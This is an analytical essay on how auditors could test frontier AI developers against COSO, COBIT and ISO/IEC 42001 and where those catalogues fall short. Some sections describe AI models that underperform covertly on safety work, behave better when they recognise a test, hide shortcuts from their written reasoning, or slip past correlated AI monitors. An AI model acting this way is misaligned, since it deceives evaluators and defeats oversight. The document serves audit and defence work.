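The objective requires a decision rather than an acknowledgement because a person can acknowledge an escalation by pressing "received" on a phone and then go back to sleep.

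The main objection is the number of alarms. A 50-task test often fails to clear a model that is below the threshold, and people who receive many alarms stop taking them seriously. A larger test helps, and so does a rule that one decision covers later tests of the same version unless they show a worse result. Some unnecessary alarms will still take up part of a safety officer's evening, which seems reasonable as long as she can decide quickly that most uses may continue.

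A concern about an executive can follow the same pattern, with different people and a longer time limit. It might go first to one independent director, with a second as deputy. If there is no decision after three days, it might then go to every director not accused in it.

### Evidence that it works

The auditor tests the design by checking that every shift on the rota has an officer and a deputy, and that both can restrict the model. She then enters an invented result into a test copy of the system at three in the morning, with the officer's and deputy's phones switched off, and checks whether access ends after four hours.

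To test operation, suppose the computing logs show 24 evaluations in the past year, nine of which did not clear the model. For each of the nine, the auditor compares the times of the decisive task, the alert's arrival, the decision and the start of any restriction on the servers. She should look at the slowest case rather than the average, since eight answers within ten minutes can hide one that took three days. She also reads the reasons recorded for the decisions, because nine identical approvals, each written within a minute, suggest that nobody looked at the results.

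With nine clean cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 28%, at 95% confidence. One unannounced drill a week would bring the total to 61 cases a year and, if all of them are clean, lower the limit to just under 5%. This holds only if the drills resemble real alerts and arrive at random hours, and staff can't tell that they are drills.

COBIT suggests counting the incidents that staff escalate, but the count may fall either because there are fewer incidents or because people have stopped reporting them. The auditor therefore starts from events that should have led to an escalation, such as filter failures in the server logs, and looks for the ones that didn't.

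Logs don't contain the concerns that employees kept to themselves, but an anonymous survey can show how many employees and contractors know about the channel and would use it. The auditor can also submit a test report and ask the IT department to identify the sender; if it succeeds, the channel is not anonymous. She can compare the pay, duties and employment of employees who reported under their own names with those of their colleagues over the following year. If a company with thousands of staff receives no reports in a year, she has reason to examine the channel more closely.

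An auditor learns more about incident response from an exercise than from a written plan. She gives the response team a fictional scenario in which model weights are stolen and someone is later injured, and releases the facts gradually over two days. Afterwards she asks each member when New York's 72-hour reporting period began, and compares the answers with the hour at which the facts first supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

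## Where does none of the three catalogues reach?

COSO holds that companies do not need a new control framework for generative AI. In the 2026 guidance, Emett and colleagues adapt the existing five components and 17 principles "instead of creating a separate governance framework". They argue that the principles never depended on a particular technology, because they describe what a company needs to reach its objectives reliably. Keeping them is also practical, since auditors already know how to test against COSO.

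In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits designed for frontier AI, in which outside experts would examine a developer's models, computing hardware and governance, with deep access to confidential information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors could define their own measures and criteria rather than only checking those the company chose. Gomez and colleagues add that certificates such as those from ISO support particular technical claims. In late 2025 they found little evidence that anyone was checking a developer's governance as a whole, or its compliance with its own safety framework.

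Emett and colleagues wrote for companies that use AI, and their claim is convincing for those companies. A wrongly posted invoice is the kind of error that COSO's principles have covered since 1992. The dispute is harder to settle for a frontier developer, whose worst failures would be rare and very large, and would mostly harm outsiders.

Under clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company must add whatever controls its risks require beyond those in Annex A. Defenders of the catalogues can therefore answer almost any claim of a gap by arguing that the company should have added the missing control. For example, a developer cannot excuse poor protection of its model weights by noting that no control in the annex mentions them.

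That reply is correct about the company's duty but is of little help to the auditor. The duty depends on the company's own risk assessment and criteria for acceptable risk. If the company does add a control, the clause contains no standard for judging whether the control is good.

One can test whether the catalogues cover a matter by imagining a company that has done nothing about it. If doing nothing makes the company fail an entry in any of the catalogues, the matter is covered and the company has left that entry blank. If the company can still meet every entry, the catalogues have a gap.

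| Matter | Closest entries | Blank or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of catastrophic risk | ISO clause 6.1.1, COBIT EDM03 | Having a limit is a blank; how high it may be is a gap |
| Withdrawal of a commitment to halt | ISO A.2.4 | Gap |
| Models that behave differently in tests | ISO clause 9.1, COSO principle 13 | Blank, but nobody knows how to fill it completely |
| Training and internal deployment | ISO A.5 and A.6.1.3 | Mostly a blank |
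| Theft of model weights | COBIT DSS05 | Blank that information security standards can fill |
| AI systems that operate controls | COSO principles 10 and 16 | Checking them is a blank; their independence from each other is a gap |

### How much catastrophic risk is acceptable

A company with no risk limit fails clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. But no entry in any of the three catalogues would rule out a limit for being too high. Under ISO's guidance, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it, a company's AI policy should reflect the amount of risk it "is willing to pursue or retain". That works for most business risks, because the company that takes the risk also bears much of the loss, but most victims of a catastrophe would have had no say in the decision to take the risk.

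The three catalogues also have no entry for the combined risk from companies that each set their own limits. Suppose five developers each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. All five could still pass an audit of their risk criteria, because the catalogues deal with one organisation at a time.

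Deciding how many deaths are acceptable is arguably a job for legislators rather than a standards committee, which is a good reason to leave the level of acceptable risk out of a control catalogue. But the laws now in force also leave that level to the developers, so the gap will remain until somebody else fills it. In the meantime, auditors can state the limit in their report. A reader learns much more from "the board accepts a 1% chance per year" than from "the board has approved risk criteria".

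### Withdrawing a commitment to halt

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a November statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The catalogues partly address how a company makes such a change. Control A.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires regular reviews of the AI policy, and clause 7.5.3 requires version control of documents, but neither restricts what the company may remove. The guidance lists "business circumstances" among the changes a policy review should respond to.

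Suppose a test on Monday shows that a new model has reached the threshold at which the company's policy requires a halt. On Tuesday the chief executive approves a new version of the policy without that requirement, and on Wednesday the model goes on sale. An auditor would find a dated policy, an authorised approval, and a launch that complied with the policy in force. Management override means breaking a rule that still exists, so it does not cover this case, in which the chief executive removed the rule before the launch.

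Developers need to be able to change their policies. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and Anthropic's argument about the effect of pausing unilaterally deserves an answer. A reasonable objective would therefore restrict when a change takes effect, for example: "A commitment to halt continues to apply to every model whose training began before the company announced the withdrawal." Under this rule, the company could not release a halted model by withdrawing the commitment, but it could plan its next model under the new policy.

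The company could adopt this objective under clause 6.1.3, but the chief executive could then withdraw it along with the halt. The rule holds only if it is written into something executives cannot change alone, such as the company's charter, a contract with a large customer, or a law. Control catalogues describe how an organisation governs itself, so probably none of them could close this gap. An auditor can still collect every version of the policy from the past two years and compare the dates of the changes with those of the test results. A commitment that disappeared a day after a model reached its threshold belongs in the audit report, even if the company followed its own procedure.

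### Models that behave differently in a test

OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use.

The catalogues address some kinds of deception, but not a model's deception of its evaluators. Under COSO's principle 8, on fraud, Emett and colleagues warn of deepfakes, synthetic records and crafted prompts that manipulate a model. They also mention AI agents with too much freedom to act, but they do not consider that a system might distort the results of its own evaluation. ISO's guidance on testing covers whether the test data represent the intended use, but not whether the model can tell test data from actual use.

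The sampling methods that auditors rely on can become invalid when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of the real tasks where it has the opportunity. It recognises 80% of test tasks and behaves well in all of them, so its failure rate in testing is only 2%. The chance that 59 test tasks show no failure is 0.98^59, or about 30%. An auditor with this sample would conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%, but the rate in real use is 10%. If the model had behaved the same way in tests as in use, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 1 in 500.

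A model may behave differently on safety tests than in ordinary work. An auditor can raise this problem under clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires methods that ensure valid results, or under COSO's principle 13, on the quality of information, but none of the three catalogues has a control objective specifically for it. The following objective could begin to fill the gap: "The company relies on a good safety result only after comparing the model's behaviour on tasks that look like tests with its behaviour on tasks that look like ordinary work."

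To test whether the control operates, the auditor could pick ten results that supported a release and ask for the comparison behind each. A large difference between the two kinds of task is strong evidence that the test result is misleading. A small difference is weaker evidence that the result is reliable, because the model may have recognised the disguised tests too. Brundage and colleagues list sandbagging among behaviours that are hard to detect, and suggest that auditors also study the model's internal workings. Since no current method gives certainty, an objective can require only the best method available.

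### Training and internal deployment

Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it. Gomez and colleagues mention theft, misuse by staff, and harmful actions by the model. They also found that outside checks largely ignored internal use before release.

A developer that never considered the risks of training would fail several entries in ISO/IEC 42001. The impact assessment under clause 6.1.4 covers the development of an AI system as well as its use, and the controls in group A.5 apply throughout the system's life. The guidance for A.6.1.3 calls for approvals at various stages, which could include the start of training.

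ISO/IEC 42001 is vague where an auditor needs detail. A company may define its own life-cycle stages, so it could treat six months of training as a single stage with one approval at the beginning. The standard requires event logs only while a system is in use, and a company could argue that a model in training is not yet in use, even if it already runs code on the company's servers. No control in Annex A requires a complete list of training runs.

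Training differs from most activities that these controls cover because the model being controlled changes all the time. Emett and colleagues advise companies to reassess risk before a significant change affects operations. This is easy to apply to a software update with a set date. But a model in training may gain the ability to exploit a security flaw between March and May without anyone having decided to make a change. The developer could fill this gap with the following objective: "Training continues past each checkpoint only if the safety officer has reviewed tests of the model's current abilities and confirmed that the security around it is sufficient." The developer would set the checkpoints in advance, for example at each doubling of the computing power used.

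The auditor can compare the checkpoint dates in the training logs with the dates of the safety officer's decisions. She should also check whether training continued while the officer was deciding. If a review takes ten days and the run does not stop, the model will have had ten more days of training by the time the officer signs.

### Theft of model weights

ISO/IEC 42001 mentions model theft as one example in its guidance on documenting a system's design. COBIT's DSS05 covers security services in general, so a developer with no protection at all would fail it. Information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST 800-53 contain the more detailed controls. Gomez and colleagues class the protection of model weights as a system-level control and note that the skills of traditional IT and security auditors transfer well to that level.

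*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models that companies host for customers, maps seven groups of frameworks and regulations onto a set of security goals. It similarly finds that, with one exception, the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 address those goals only at the level of the management system. It also finds no framework that requires a provider to let customers verify which model answered their request, although some services deviate from the model they advertise. A customer who relies on a developer's safety report may therefore be using a model that the report does not cover.

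Even a good management system standard for security leaves the developer to decide which thieves it wants to stop. Measures that defeat a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service. Theft of model weights is also harder to repair than most breaches, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

An auditor could use this objective: "No person or program, acting alone, can copy a full set of weights out of the company's systems." To test it, security specialists would try to copy out a harmless file of the same size using an ordinary engineer's account. They should repeat the attempt using an AI agent's account, since an agent that writes code may have wider access than most employees.

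### AI systems that operate the controls

Developers can use AI to review code, watch other AI systems and grade safety tests. Emett and colleagues encourage this, arguing that AI can do monitoring that would otherwise be impractical at scale. They recommend checking a system's output against independent models and acknowledge that the monitoring systems must also be monitored.

The benefit of a second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If the mistakes have a correlation r, the share that both miss is

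p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that is 5.5%, so 55 of 1,000 dangerous actions would get past both monitors instead of 10. Correlation is likely if the two models learned from similar data, and more likely if one is a modified copy of the other.

COSO and COBIT both call for separation of duties between people, so that an employee who makes a change cannot also approve it. A developer could assign one AI agent to write a change and another to approve it, give them separate accounts, and appear to comply. But if both agents run on the same model, the second will probably miss the same flaws as the first. Emett and colleagues use the word "independent" for the models in a cross-check but do not define it, and no entry requires a company to measure shared errors.

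A suitable objective is "Where one AI system checks another, or two check the same work, the company measures how often they fail together and keeps that rate below a limit approved in advance." The auditor can plant 200 known errors and count how many both systems miss. If each system misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about two of the same errors. If both miss eleven, the second system adds much less protection than it seems to.

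Planted errors are also limited, because they resemble errors somebody has already thought of. For the most dangerous actions, a person should also review a random sample of those that both systems passed. That person has to be able to judge the work, which will become harder as the models produce more of it and at a higher level.

### A penalty that reached the wrong text

Human and AI reviewers often read a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this text. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

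Change control covers the accident itself. Under COBIT's BAI06, an auditor can ask who approved the penalty, what it was supposed to apply to, and whether anyone compared the settings with the plan. Emett and colleagues also want companies to put models and their configurations under change control, as they do with other IT assets. Once engineers correct the setting and record the correction, the company has done what these entries require.

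The remaining problem is the effect on the evidence. A reviewer who counted the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a 61% improvement, and the habit could persist in a model from such a run after engineers had fixed the setting. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to this problem, because it requires a company to review the consequences of unintended changes. But reviewers usually look for consequences in the records, which this change had made less complete.

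The company therefore needs a measurement that does not rely on the model's written reasoning. It can set programming tasks in which software detects shortcuts from the result, such as editing the test instead of fixing the program, and count how many of them the reasoning mentions. A control objective could read: "Reviewers rely on a model's written reasoning only if the latest test shows that the reasoning leaves out no more than 15% of known shortcuts. The test is repeated after every change to training." Only the lower of Google's two figures would meet this limit.

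Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Another developer could adopt that as a rule. An auditor could then search the training settings for penalties based on the reasoning text, which would be much quicker than measuring the damage afterwards.

### Studies that rate the frameworks

Two studies have given frameworks marks for how well they cover AI. The earlier one, McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024), in *From COBIT to ISO 42001*, looked at four frameworks from the point of view of companies that adopt large language models. The researchers gave each a pass or a fail in seven areas, such as incident response and data security. They did this separately for opportunities, risks and readiness for the EU's AI Act:

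| Framework | Opportunities | Risks | AI Act readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| COBIT 2019 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

None of the four frameworks dealt adequately with misleading content that a model generates. COBIT was not written for AI, but the researchers gave it a high mark for the AI Act because its general provisions on oversight, monitoring and incidents seemed to match the Act's requirements. The mark is therefore weak evidence that a company following COBIT would comply with the Act.

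The method also has weaknesses. The researchers had two language models, ChatGPT-4 and Claude, check their conclusions, and restarted the analysis whenever either model disagreed. The models' final agreement is weak evidence that the conclusions are right, because the process could not end without it and both models may have made the same mistakes. Two human experts then reviewed the result. The study also describes the NIST framework as offering the most comprehensive set of opportunities, but gives it the lowest mark in that category. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as one of the first academic assessments of ISO/IEC 42001.

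*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, July 2026) rated five frameworks against ten causes of failure in government bodies. "Full" meant explicit controls, "partial" meant general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "none" meant no relevant provision. COBIT received "partial" for five causes and "none" for the other five. ISO/IEC 42001 received "full" for one cause (opaque AI decisions), "partial" for five and "none" for four. All five frameworks received "none" for alert fatigue and for shadow AI, the use of AI tools that an organisation has not approved.

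Most of the partial ratings are blanks in the sense used here. Alert fatigue also matters to a frontier developer, because staff who receive too many false alarms from AI monitors may overlook a real one. Another of the ten causes, "speed asymmetry", is the difference between the minutes it takes an employee to adopt a new tool and the months or years it takes to write a rule. It applies to the catalogues too, since ISACA took about eight years to move from COBIT 2019 to COBIT 7.

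Salahuddin and colleagues describe their ratings as analytical judgements that still need testing through case studies and interviews. Some judgements look unreliable. They say that none of the five frameworks addresses the "governance vacuum", in which no unit is responsible for staff use of AI, but their table gives all five a partial rating. They also attribute an "Explain" function to NIST's AI framework just after listing its four functions, none of which has that name.

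Neither study rated COSO, and neither covered capability thresholds, commitments to halt or the risks of training a frontier model. A framework's score depends heavily on the list of problems the researchers start from, so ISO/IEC 42001's four passes out of seven in one study and one full rating out of ten in the other don't show whether it is adequate for a frontier developer.

### What newer sources add

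The most useful new catalogue for auditors is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The accompanying *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), for companies that develop and train models, list numbered test steps for each control.

For secure development, the auditor interviews the people in charge, reviews the written policies, and obtains an inventory of all models the company developed or modified during the period. She compares the inventory with the training logs and deployment systems. If the inventory has 40 models and the logs show 46 runs that produced one, she has six to ask about. This check covers training runs, which Annex A does not, at least when they appear in the logs. She then picks a sample of models and looks for evidence that each went through adversarial testing before release. She also checks that the company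 digitally signs its model weights, tracks their versions, and validates them before deployment.

Other steps cover who may approve a model's move to the next stage, how the company protects its interfaces against model theft, and whether it retests a model after correcting a fault. The guidelines on audit and application security are weaker on catastrophic risk. Their examples of model risk include bias, hallucination, drift and data leakage, but they do not mention capability thresholds. They call for a "representative sample" without specifying its size. Under these guidelines, an auditor may accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a record of independent assessment but should confirm that its scope includes the training environment, because the certificate could cover only another part of the company, such as the sales division.

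Brundage and colleagues address a different problem, which is how much confidence an audit deserves. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model from outside, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
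| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, logs, decision records and staff | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, data and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million a year |
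| 4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections, checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million a year |

They call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year. They expected levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, and only with large investments. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

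At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, investigate sandbagging, and read release checklists and escalation logs. They also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models to confirm that they are the same model. These checks do more than the catalogues to deal with misleading test results. Auditors cannot find large training runs that a company keeps out of its records until level 3, where they account for the computing power it used.

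An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically runs for three years, but Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse as soon as one of its main assumptions fails. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they happen, and a deployed model's behaviour continuously. Under that rule, an accident like the one at Google would cancel any earlier finding that reviewers could rely on the model's written reasoning. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors would draw a negative conclusion instead of leaving the matter out of their report.

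A higher audit level means that the auditors examined the developer more thoroughly, which doesn't make the developer safer. They would measure the developer against its own policies, the law and industry practice, so a level 3 audit could establish with high confidence that it had kept to a risk limit that was far too high.
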